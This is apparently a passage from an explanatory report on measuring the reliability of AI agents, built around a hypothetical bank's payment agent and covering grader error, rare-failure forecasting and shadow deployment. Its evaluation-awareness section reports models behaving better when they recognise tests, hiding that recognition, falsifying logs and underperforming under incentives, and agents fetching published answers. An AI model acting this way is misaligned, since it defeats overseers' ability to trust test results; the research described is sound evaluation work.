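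Discrimination matters especially to the hypothetical bank because it wants the agent to pass doubtful payments to a clerk. On τ-bench, most models' stated confidence did not distinguish the tasks they got right from those they got wrong. Calibration improved in recent models, but an agent can be well calibrated on average even if its confidence does not show which payments are wrong. The study also measured the agent's confidence after it had finished the task, when an irrevocable transfer would already have been made.

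The researchers keep safety out of the average because severe violations are rare, and an average can hide them. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have an excellent average. They recommend that any decline in safety block approval, whatever the other scores.

But their safety score is itself an average. It multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity, then subtracts the result from 1. Low, medium and high severity have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The second-ranked agent on the dashboard broke a rule in about 6% of tasks and still scored 0.97. With these weights, emptying a company's account would count only four times as much as a low-severity violation. The bank would do better to report severe failures separately and measure them in money. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations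 on τ-bench, although recent models committed fewer of them.

The study can be used to compare agents, but it is far too small to justify approving one for irreversible work. Even if an agent broke no rules in the 26 τ-bench tasks, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 11% under the zero-failure rule, counting each task once. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, suggests that autonomous agents in high-stakes work need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stop mattering. The bank's target of one wrong transfer a year is 73 times stricter than 99.999%.

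### When the grader is wrong

Grading mistakes can distort all of these scores. Of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, 24 had faults such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions, so the Princeton study used only the other 26. Accuracy was higher on those tasks, and calibration usually looked better too. A wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and correct look overconfident.

Two numbers describe how good a grader is. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of real failures that it flags. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of correct outputs that it passes. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the grader will on average report a rate of

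q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

The first part comes from real failures and the second from correct outputs that the grader flags by mistake. Rearranging gives the true rate:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% flags 8% of outputs. The formula gives a true failure rate of 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5%, so more than half of the flags are false.

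The correction works well enough when failures are common, but not when they are rare. Suppose the invented transfer agent fails once in 100,000 transfers, and its grader catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of correct transfers. In a million test transfers, the agent will fail about ten times. The grader will catch nine or ten of those failures and also flag about 1,000 correct transfers. The observed failure rate will be about 0.101%, compared with 0.100% for an agent that never fails.

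In principle the formula can recover that difference, but only if the bank knows the grader's false-positive rate almost exactly. If the rate is really 0.101% and the bank enters 0.1%, the estimated failure rate doubles. To measure the false-positive rate to within 0.001 percentage points at 95% confidence, the bank would need about 38 million transfers that it already knew were correct.

Even if the bank knew the grader's error rates exactly, the number of false flags would still vary by chance. The bank would have to grade about 43 million test transfers to shrink the margin of error to the size of the failure rate. With a perfect grader, 300,000 failure-free transfers would be enough to support an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on the failure rate.

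So a grader with 0.1% false positives can't measure such a rate by itself, but it can narrow the search. Clerks could recheck the 1,000 or so flagged transfers in each million and find the nine or ten real mistakes. They would not see the failures the grader missed, so the bank would still need to estimate the grader's sensitivity, for example from the deliberately wrong transfers described earlier. That estimate holds only if the planted mistakes resemble real ones. If the grader runs on the same language model as the agent, the two may also misread the same invoices.

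The Princeton safety scores rely on a language model to judge violations, a weakness that Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. The model judged that the most compliant agent broke a rule in about 1% of tasks. If it wrongly flagged 1% of tasks, an agent that broke no rules would get the same result.

### When the agent recognises the test

More tests and better graders won't help if an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Suppose the hypothetical agent recognises 80% of the bank's test requests and handles them so carefully that it never fails. If it fails on one in 1,000 of the requests it takes to be real, the test will show one failure in 5,000.

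*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. Saying so is the easiest to observe, because many models write out their reasoning before they act. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI looked for remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment" during the training of the company's o3 model. The share of alignment tests with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during one stretch of training that aimed at ability rather than safety.

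A model's written remark that it is being tested may not affect what it does. Researchers can check by editing the written reasoning and seeing whether the model's action changes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises one such experiment by Schoen and colleagues (2025), in which reasoning about being tested made models less likely to act covertly. Some of the apparent benefit of training against scheming may therefore have come from the models' awareness of the test.

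Testers can also change a model's internal signals to check whether it behaves better because it recognises a test. In a talk titled *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed signals associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned testing less and misbehaved more. This is fairly strong evidence that awareness of being tested had improved the results, although suppressing the signals may also have affected behaviour in other ways.

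The effect of test awareness varies by model and by behaviour. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, found that increasing or reducing models' test awareness changed their safety behaviour, but not always in the same direction. *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppressing awareness made that model more cooperative with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* calls the overall evidence mixed and cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), who found that stated awareness of being tested had only a limited effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved on benchmarks.

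Some of this disagreement may come from treating all awareness of being tested as the same. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined how the model Qwen3-32B responded to harmful requests. When the model's reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when its reasoning described a test of its boundaries, so a model can recognise a test and still misjudge what the tester wants.

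A model that doesn't mention testing in its reasoning may still behave differently in tests. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained coding models to use a harmless programming habit more often in apparent tests, then removed every detectable mention of testing from the models' reasoning. One model still showed a gap of 7.0% between apparent tests and apparent real use, and another showed a gap of 65.3%. Because the researchers trained this behaviour deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often it arises by itself. However, Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 also found cases in which the model believed it was in a test and did not say so.

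Training results become hard to interpret for the same reason. In one OpenAI test, models had an incentive to falsify a log. The share of runs with reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between a late stage of o3's training and its release, and the share with misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its reasoning about grading and oversight. In another test, which gave the model a reason to underperform, both shares rose.

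Developers and evaluators already discount some results because models may recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2025), decided not to publish full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust them to represent behaviour in real situations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

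Most of this research concerns deception, rule-breaking and harmful requests, and leaves open whether awareness also changes the rate of ordinary mistakes, such as misreading an account number. An agent that expects to be graded might check its work more carefully, though this wouldn't help it avoid mistakes it can't notice. The bank can at least remove obvious clues, such as round amounts and account numbers like 12345678, but such clues are easy to overlook. The Princeton researchers found that the file paths they gave their agents contained the benchmark's name, and that some agents had gone straight to websites that published the answers.

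## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

An agent that made 100 wrong transfers a year, when the invented bank's target is one, would still have an 87% chance of completing 10,000 independent test transfers without a mistake. Passing a test of that size is therefore weak evidence that an agent meets the target, and the bank may never collect the 22 million suitable test cases it would need. Testers have three other ways to learn about failures that their test set does not contain. These methods rest on different assumptions, and only two of them give a failure rate.

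| Method | What it assumes | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating from near-failures | The rarest inputs continue the pattern of the riskiest inputs tested | A forecast of the rate |
| Importance sampling: testing dangerous cases more often, then reweighting | The tester knows how common each case really is, and the tests reach every way of failing | An estimate of the rate |
| Searching for failures directly | The search looks in the right places | Examples of failures, but no rate |

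### Measuring near-failures

A test usually records only whether an output was right or wrong. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures each input's elicitation probability, the probability that the model produces a given behaviour when sampled on that input. The hypothetical agent might handle two payment requests correctly in a test, yet fail on one of them once in a million runs and on the other once in a thousand. Both requests would get the same test score, although the agent is a thousand times more likely to fail on the second.

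From these probabilities, Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for a deployment with n inputs:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the n inputs.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- **Aggregate risk** is the probability of seeing the behaviour at least once if the model answers each input once. If the elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, it equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

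Aggregate risk matches the bank's target most closely, because the agent handles each request once and a wrong transfer costs the same however risky the request was. The other two are more useful for finding requests that a clerk should handle. None of the three measures how much money a failure loses, so tail loss needs separate measures.

### From ten scores to a forecast

Elicitation probabilities can range from nearly 1 down to one in a trillion or less, so Jones and colleagues convert each one to a score:

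ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. The score ψ increases with the probability p, from about −2.6 when p is one in a million to about 0.4 when p is one half.

Now let S(ψ) be the share of inputs that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, shows that the highest of many independent values tends towards one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of S falls in a straight line at high scores:

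log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope, a, is negative. Jones and colleagues give a reason to expect the Gumbel type, by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, but they do not prove it. They take the ten highest scores in the test set, estimate from each score's rank what share of inputs would exceed it, and fit the line by ordinary least squares.

The forecast follows by extending the line. Let Q(n) be the score that one input in n exceeds, so that S = 1/n at that score. Then

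log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b

−log n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The paper's formula has log n − b instead of log n + b, but the minus sign does not follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) restates the method with the correct sign. The last step converts the score back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

Suppose the invented bank finds that one test request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁵. Two points are enough to fix a line, with a = −12.63 and b = −37.77. The arithmetic is easier to follow in powers of ten. On this line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies the exponent by the same amount, here 5/6:

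| One request in | Exponent (−log₁₀ p) | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 5 | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 4.17 | 0.007% |
| 100,000 | 3.47 | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.89 | 0.13% |

So the riskiest request in a million would fail about once in 780 runs. With the sign as printed, the formula would give a failure rate of 98% for that request. It would also give 97% for the riskiest request in 100, whose failure rate the bank had measured at one in a million.

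The same line gives the other two quantities. About one request in 630,000 would have an elicitation probability above 0.1%. For aggregate risk, the 10,000 riskiest requests in a million would together have about a 6% chance of producing at least one wrong transfer, although each is unlikely to produce one by itself.

These forecasts are sensitive to the measurements. If the one-in-1,000 request had an elicitation probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁵, the forecast for the one-in-a-million request would rise from 0.13% to 0.55%. If that probability were 5 × 10⁻⁶, the forecast would fall to 0.02%. The forecast also depends on the choice of scale. Drawing a straight line through the logarithms of p and n, without the second logarithm in ψ, would give a forecast of 1%.

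### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous information. For each of 19 chemical and biological substances, a language model wrote 100,000 requests designed to extract instructions. The researchers measured how likely four older models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each) were to reply with one particular harmful sentence. Each forecast of worst-query risk used between 100 and 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among another 10,000 to 90,000.

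For comparison, they also fitted a normal curve to all the scores in the test set, which assumes that −log p is log-normally distributed. Ordinary requests mostly determine that fit, whereas the Gumbel method uses only the ten riskiest requests. In a second set of experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions with a misaligned option, such as resisting a shutdown, under 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

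| Forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, harmful keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, harmful sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The Gumbel method beat the baseline throughout, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. The errors also varied widely. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the truth. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The tiny error for misaligned choices is only modest evidence for the method, since there were only two options and the highest probabilities were already large.

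For an approver, underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. The Gumbel method underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Schwarzer and Niekum found that the method tends to overestimate partly because the usual way of assigning ranks makes the top scores look slightly less rare than they are, which tilts the line towards higher forecasts. This bias helps when the action is irreversible, but a forecast that is too low about a third of the time can't serve as an upper bound at 95% confidence.

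Measuring the elicitation probabilities can also take more runs than the test the forecast is meant to replace. To see a one-in-a-million failure once, the bank would have to run that request about a million times. For 1,000 requests, that would take a billion runs, compared with 22 million for the zero-failure test. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by computing the probability of one fixed sentence directly from the model's token probabilities, which takes a single pass through the model. An agent that reasons before it pays can choose the wrong account after many different chains of reasoning, so a single pass can't give the total probability of that failure.

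In a smaller experiment, the researchers did sample real answers. They drew 100 or 500 from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each request and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts were good, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. But samples of that size can only measure probabilities of roughly one in several hundred or higher, and the bank's problem is far rarer.

### When the line stops being a guide

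The most serious danger is a separate failure mechanism that common inputs do not trigger at all. Suppose one request in 100,000 includes an invoice that names both a company and its liquidator, and the hypothetical agent always pays the wrong account in these cases. A test set of 1,000 requests has a 99% chance of containing none of them. The line in the worked example would predict a 0.03% failure rate for the one-in-100,000 request, when the true rate is 100%, and the agent would misdirect 73 payments a year. Fitting the line better would not help. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a forecaster who sees only common inputs cannot succeed when the model's behaviour on them provides almost no information about how it treats rare ones.

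They also found this kind of error in real data. They took user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a line fitted to 250 prompts came out 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest scores among 2,050 others. That extrapolation was only about eightfold, whereas the bank would need to extrapolate 730-fold to get from 10,000 test requests to a year's traffic.

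A second problem is that the sample may not reach the tail. The ten highest scores out of 100 may still follow the pattern of ordinary requests. The forecast will be too low if the true curve bends upwards further out, and too high if it bends downwards. This is probably part of why Jones and colleagues got better results from larger test sets. The bank could check for bending by fitting the line to 1,000 requests and predicting the highest score among 100,000 more. A good match would support the line as far as one request in 100,000, but not beyond.

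The kind of input may also change. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment inputs from the same source, so their results show only what happens when the number of inputs grows. If the bank starts accepting scanned invoices, the line fitted to typed invoices no longer describes the inputs the system receives.

Adversaries change the inputs deliberately. The people simulated in the experiments did not adapt to the model's answers, but real fraudsters would reuse any wording that worked. As a result, a request that honest customers would almost never send might arrive every day.

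Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tune the model (train it further) to bring its highest scores closer to the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst risks. The training compares forecasts from small samples with scores from much larger ones, so it can correct only for rare cases that the larger samples contain.

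### Sampling dangerous cases more often

If the bank already suspects which requests are dangerous, it can test more of them. Suppose that one real request in 10,000 names two accounts. A random test of 10,000 requests would contain about one. The bank could instead build a test in which 5,000 of the 10,000 requests name two accounts, and then give each result a weight:

weight = how common the input is in real traffic ÷ how common it is in the test

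A two-account request gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, and any other request gets a weight of about 2. Say the agent fails on 50 of the two-account requests and on none of the others. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failures' weights divided by the number of tests:

(50 × 0.0002) / 10,000 = 0.000001

At a failure rate of one in a million, random testing would need about 50 million requests to produce 50 failures. Importance sampling can estimate the rate with fewer requests, and on average it gives the right answer as long as the test has some chance of including every input on which the agent can fail.

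The estimate is good for the failures the bank thought of, but the bank knows much less about the rest. The 5,000 other requests represent 99.99% of real traffic, and passing all of them supports an upper bound of 0.06% on their failure rate at 95% confidence, which is 600 times the estimate. The usual error bars would not show this uncertainty, because they reflect only the failures that occurred. An approver should ask for a separate upper bound on the failure rate for ordinary requests.

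Software can learn where to concentrate the tests. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three small models school mathematics problems built from templates, each with about 100,000 variations. Failures clustered around particular values. In one template, 82% of one model's errors involved the fraction 2/7. The researchers began with random variations, shifted the sampling towards values that appeared in failures, and repeated this ten times. They kept some random variations in every sample so that every input could still be drawn.

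In the best case, Kim and colleagues reached the same precision as random sampling with 156 times fewer runs. Most of the gains were far smaller, and there was almost none where errors were spread widely. The method also can't improve its sampling after a round that produces no failures. They left out combinations of model and template with too few failures. One of the rates they measured, 0.0254%, is about 1,900 times the invented bank's target. At the target rate, a first round of 100,000 random requests would have a 99% chance of producing no failures.

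Importance sampling can also handle the other source of randomness, the variation in a model's answers to the same input. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed that checking one answer per request can miss harmful replies. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. Only 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful reply when the model gave its most likely answer, but 74% produced at least one when it answered each request 10,000 times.

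To avoid that many runs, the researchers altered the model's internal signals to make an unsafe version that often gave harmful answers. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each one by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's. The results matched those of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, but the comparison runs of 10,000 answers were far too small to check estimates that low.

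The method requires access to the model's weights (the numbers set during training), which a bank that rents a commercial model will not have. It also requires a suitable bad twin. Researchers know how to make a model refuse less, but the bank would need an agent that misdirects payments in the same ways as its own agent, only more often. If the twin makes different mistakes, the estimate may miss the ones the bank's agent would make.

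In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend the token preferences of the model Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that rarely refuses. They measure how often various blends comply with a harmful request, then extrapolate to the original model. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell in a roughly straight line as the blend approached the original model, a pattern they observed but did not derive. The thirtyfold reduction in attempts applies to sorting requests by whether the model would comply at least once in 100,000 attempts, which is easier than estimating the rate accurately, as an approver needs to do.

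### Estimating probabilities of one in a billion

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, address how to estimate the probability of a model output that is too rare to find by random sampling, given a precisely defined source of inputs. They call this general problem low-probability estimation, and they studied it in small language models, using single-token outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling worked better than their alternative, which modelled how the network's internal signals vary across ordinary inputs and calculated how often those signals would lead to the rare token.

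Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs in that range, and so returns an estimate of exactly zero. An approver who did not know this would mistake a failed search for evidence that the agent never fails.

*SCARCE* (2026) estimates the probability of a rare event in stages, by multiplying the probabilities of reaching each stage from the one before. Suppose the bank could score each request by how strongly the agent leans towards a wrong account. One request in ten might pass a first threshold, one in ten of those might pass a second, and so on. After six steps, the bank would have reached a one-in-a-million event without having to observe anything rarer than one in ten. At each step, the software slightly changes the cases that passed to make new ones,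 so it doesn't run out. *SCARCE* notes that structural engineers have long used this approach.

The method works only if failures build up gradually. If the agent handles every request perfectly until an invoice mentions a liquidator, there are no intermediate thresholds leading towards the failure. Parulekar and Liu also apply the method to a model's internal signals instead of its text. To do this, they have to assume a mathematical form for those signals, and any mismatch biases the result. In their tests on models with one, two or four layers, the new method was usually more accurate than an older one when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. The older method tended to overestimate, so it could score better when underestimates counted for much more. The bank's transfers are final, so it has reason to prefer scoring that penalizes underestimates more heavily.

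Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use similar stages without access to the model's internals, which let them test two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They studied excessively long answers, which suit the method because length increases gradually. As few as 200 runs were enough for an estimate. But a random process assembled their prompts from tokens, so the probabilities apply to those artificial prompts and, as they state, do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

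A more distant possibility is to calculate the probability from the network's weights without running any inputs through it. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports such a method for a simple type of network with random, untrained weights. When the network is wide, the method needs much less computation than random sampling. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method's developers say they are still a long way from training frontier models with such methods.

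### Searching for failures directly

The last approach is to search for an input that makes the agent fail, without estimating a failure rate. People can search by hand, as in red-teaming, or software can generate inputs, keep the ones that come closest to causing a failure, and vary them further.

The search can be simple. Angell and colleagues asked a language model to reword harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, the probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording. A tester who tried only the original wording would almost certainly have concluded that Phi-4 handled the request safely.

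Jones and colleagues warn that searching for failures by optimisation can turn up real ones that are too rare ever to occur in practice. For example, a string of 40 random symbols might make the agent empty an account. That is alarming if a fraudster can send the string, but nearly irrelevant if only honest customers can use the agent.

The bank can sometimes estimate how often a known type of failure would occur by counting similar requests in its records. Suppose a tester discovers that the agent mishandles invoices with a handwritten correction, and fails on 1% of them. If 2,000 of last year's 7.3 million requests had such a correction, this flaw alone would cause about 20 wrong transfers a year. The bank would then know that the agent misses its target, whatever the other tests showed. But a search for flaws can't establish that an agent meets a numerical target, because there may be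 others that nobody has found.

A search that finds no failures is hard to interpret. The searchers may have tried the wrong kind of input, or their software may have settled on inputs that came close to a failure and missed worse ones elsewhere. Wu and Hilton use hash functions to show that no practical search could find some failures. A hash function scrambles a text into a number in a way that nobody knows how to reverse. If a model misbehaved only when the hash of its input matched a particular value, searchers could only guess which inputs would trigger the failure. But anyone who understood the mechanism could work out the probability of failure on random inputs, because each hash value is about equally likely.

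Forecasts can help testers decide where to search. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between a cheap model that could write many attacks and an expensive one that could write fewer but better ones. They picked the more successful option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time.

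Because a deliberate attacker searches for failures, searching for them in testing gives better evidence of security than measuring a failure rate. If a skilled team with full knowledge of the bank's hypothetical agent spent a month trying to redirect a payment and failed, a fraudster with less time and knowledge would probably fail too. To estimate how often the agent makes mistakes on honest requests, the bank would still need to test it on inputs that resemble its real traffic.

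## Shadow deployment and replay of real traffic

Last month's payment requests are the best available guide to next month's. Replay and shadow deployment test the candidate system on real requests, including the misspelt names, odd invoices and month-end rushes that test writers forget. Both methods log the candidate's outputs without acting on them, so its mistakes don't affect actual payments.

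### Running a candidate without letting it act

Engineers routinely test a candidate system on copies of live requests. AWS's *Shadow tests*, part of the documentation for Amazon's model-hosting service, describes the usual arrangement. The service sends a copy of each incoming request to the candidate, returns only the live system's answer to the customer, and either logs or discards the candidate's answer. Engineers then compare the two systems' response times and error rates. This comparison catches a candidate that is too slow or keeps crashing, but not one that promptly returns a wrong account number.

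To catch wrong account numbers, the hypothetical bank has to compare the transfer agent's decisions with its clerks'. The clerks go on making the payments, while the agent receives a copy of each request and logs the payment it would have made. The bank should give the agent no working access to the payment service, because if the agent also paid, the supplier would receive the money twice. Telling the agent not to pay isn't enough, because the test is partly about whether it follows instructions.

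If the agent and the clerks disagree on 0.5% of requests, or 100 a day, somebody has to review each disagreement and decide who was right. Many will be harmless (the agent might have split one payment into two), some will be the agent's mistakes, and a few will be the clerks' mistakes, which are worth counting for comparison with the agent's. Comparing records can't reveal mistakes that both made, such as accepting the same forged invoice, because the records match.

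Replaying older requests helps with these shared mistakes, because by then some customers will have complained about money that never arrived. The bank can also replay one request many times to see whether a correct payment was partly luck. But a replay can give the agent information that wasn't available when the request was made. If the bank's database held a wrong account number for a supplier in March and a clerk corrected it in April, a replay in May that reads the current database will give the agent the right number and hide the mistake it would have made in March. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a framework for running models inside hospital record systems, similarly warns that researchers sometimes select past patients using facts that emerged only after the model would have made its prediction. Running the model silently on current patients exposes the error, because those facts don't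 exist yet.

### A silent trial in a hospital

In medicine, a shadow deployment is usually called a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model examined ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys and predicted which kidneys had a blockage that would need surgery. On held-back images from the original data, it had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.90. AUC measures ranking, and a score of 1 is perfect while 0.5 is no better than guessing.

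From August to December 2020, the researchers ran the model on new patients as they came to the clinic, without showing its predictions to the clinical team. Its score fell to 0.50 on 523 kidney scans from 150 patients. At the cut-off the researchers had chosen, it predicted surgery for every kidney.

They first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the original data and had a different mix of left and right kidneys. Adjusting for age and side raised the score only to 0.51. Most of the problem came from the file format. The original images were JPEGs, which lose a little detail in compression, and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the score to about 0.85. The researchers then retrained the model with the new data included and ran a second silent trial on 711 scans from 202 patients, in which the model scored about 0.91.

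More testing on the original images would not have found this fault, because those images had all gone through the same processing. The invented bank could easily have a similar problem, for example if its test set contains neatly extracted invoice text but its live system delivers scans. The second trial also mattered, because the researchers had used the first to find and repair the fault, so the improved score on the first was no longer independent evidence.

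Hiding the predictions also kept them from influencing the outcome being measured. The researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery, and a surgeon who had seen the prediction might have been more inclined to operate. A British study, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, likewise hid the outputs of software that flags abnormal X-rays from radiologists. This eliminated automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine, but it also means that a silent trial can't measure that bias. If the bank plans to have a clerk approve the agent's larger payments, a month of shadow deployment will not show how often the clerk approves a bad one. *DEPLOYR* argues that the final test of a medical model is how its use affects patients.

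### What thirty clean days would show

In 30 days the hypothetical transfer agent would make 600,000 decisions in shadow. If the reviewers found no failures among them, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 3/600,000, or one in 200,000, by the zero-failure rule. A failure rate at that bound would still mean about 36 wrong transfers a year out of 7.3 million.

The bank's target is one misdirected payment a year. An agent that misdirected 12 a year would have a 37% chance of getting through the month without a mistake. To support the target with shadow evidence alone, the bank would need three years without a mistake, and its clerks would still do all the work during that time.

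A month of shadow deployment is much better at finding common failures. An agent that misdirected one payment in 10,000 would make about 60 mistakes, enough to show which kinds of request cause them. The bank would also learn what the agent costs to run, how long it takes on a busy afternoon and how many payments it would pass to a clerk.

Even the figure of 36 is optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers make no mistakes and that requests are independent. If a fault affects every transfer on the same day, 30 clean days are consistent with up to about 9.5% of days having such a fault. A trial in June also doesn't test the system on year-end traffic.

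### When the candidate would have changed what came next

The payment requests an agent receives can depend on its earlier actions, whereas one infant's kidney scan doesn't depend on what the software predicted about another's. If the agent overlooked an invoice in real use, the supplier would send a reminder, and the agent might then pay both the invoice and the reminder. In shadow deployment, a clerk pays the invoice on time, so the supplier doesn't send a reminder. Shadow deployment would also hide a tendency to pay again after a timeout, because the agent never sends a payment that could time out. The agent starts each morning with the accounts as the clerks left them, so its own mistakes don't carry over from the day before.

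*Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing* (Wang, Storms and Winner, 2022) describes a virtual automated car that runs in the background of a real one, receiving its sensor data but with no access to its controls. Once the virtual car brakes and the real car doesn't, their positions diverge within seconds, but the sensors still show the road from the real car's position. Wang's earlier thesis on the method, *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (2021), addresses this by converting the sensor data to the virtual car's position and limiting how long each virtual car runs.

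The errors can be large if nobody corrects for the departure. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt recorded drives as a simulation in which the driving software under test steers the car. They ran four driving systems through each scene under two conditions. In the first, the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements whatever the tested car did. In the second, those vehicles braked when something blocked their way.

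| Runs with a collision, out of 656 pairs | Recorded traffic | Traffic that reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Not the tested car's fault | 195 | 9 |
| The tested car's fault | 113 | 139 |

Nearly all the collisions in the top left cell were rear-end collisions. Typically the tested car slowed where the original car had not, and the recorded vehicle behind drove into it. The rise from 113 to 139 could be chance. Li and colleagues have not tested whether their reacting traffic behaves like real drivers, so the 9 is uncertain too, but the recording clearly caused most of the 195. The replay made the software look worse than it was, whereas the missing reminders and timeouts would make the bank's agent look better.

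It can also be hard to judge whether an action that never happened would have been right. In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, Betschinske and Peters (2025) ran a simple emergency braking system over drone recordings of nearly 59,000 km of driving. It would have braked 358 times. But the recorded driver had often reacted as well, so the absence of a crash didn't prove that the braking was unnecessary. They discarded 108 cases in which the recording ended too soon. For the rest, they calculated where the car would have gone if the driver had kept to the same path without reacting, and left the other road users on their recorded paths. They counted the braking as correct if the car would have collided with another road user.

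The rule depends on an imagined driver, but it is explicit. Betschinske and Peters designed it so that any misjudgements would count justified braking as unnecessary rather than the reverse. They note that human reviewers tend to be less consistent. A reviewer may judge that the system was right to brake for an object that wasn't there, because the scene looked dangerous for some other reason.

The bank would face the same difficulty whenever a clerk stepped in. Suppose a clerk thinks an invoice looks odd and phones the customer, who supplies a different account number. The agent running in shadow would have paid the original account. Someone has to decide whether to count that as the agent's failure or the customer's.

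Carmakers also use shadow mode to choose what data to collect. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits Tesla with first explicitly proposing this for mass-produced cars. Moments when the driver and the software disagree are worth studying even if nobody can tell which was right.

### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

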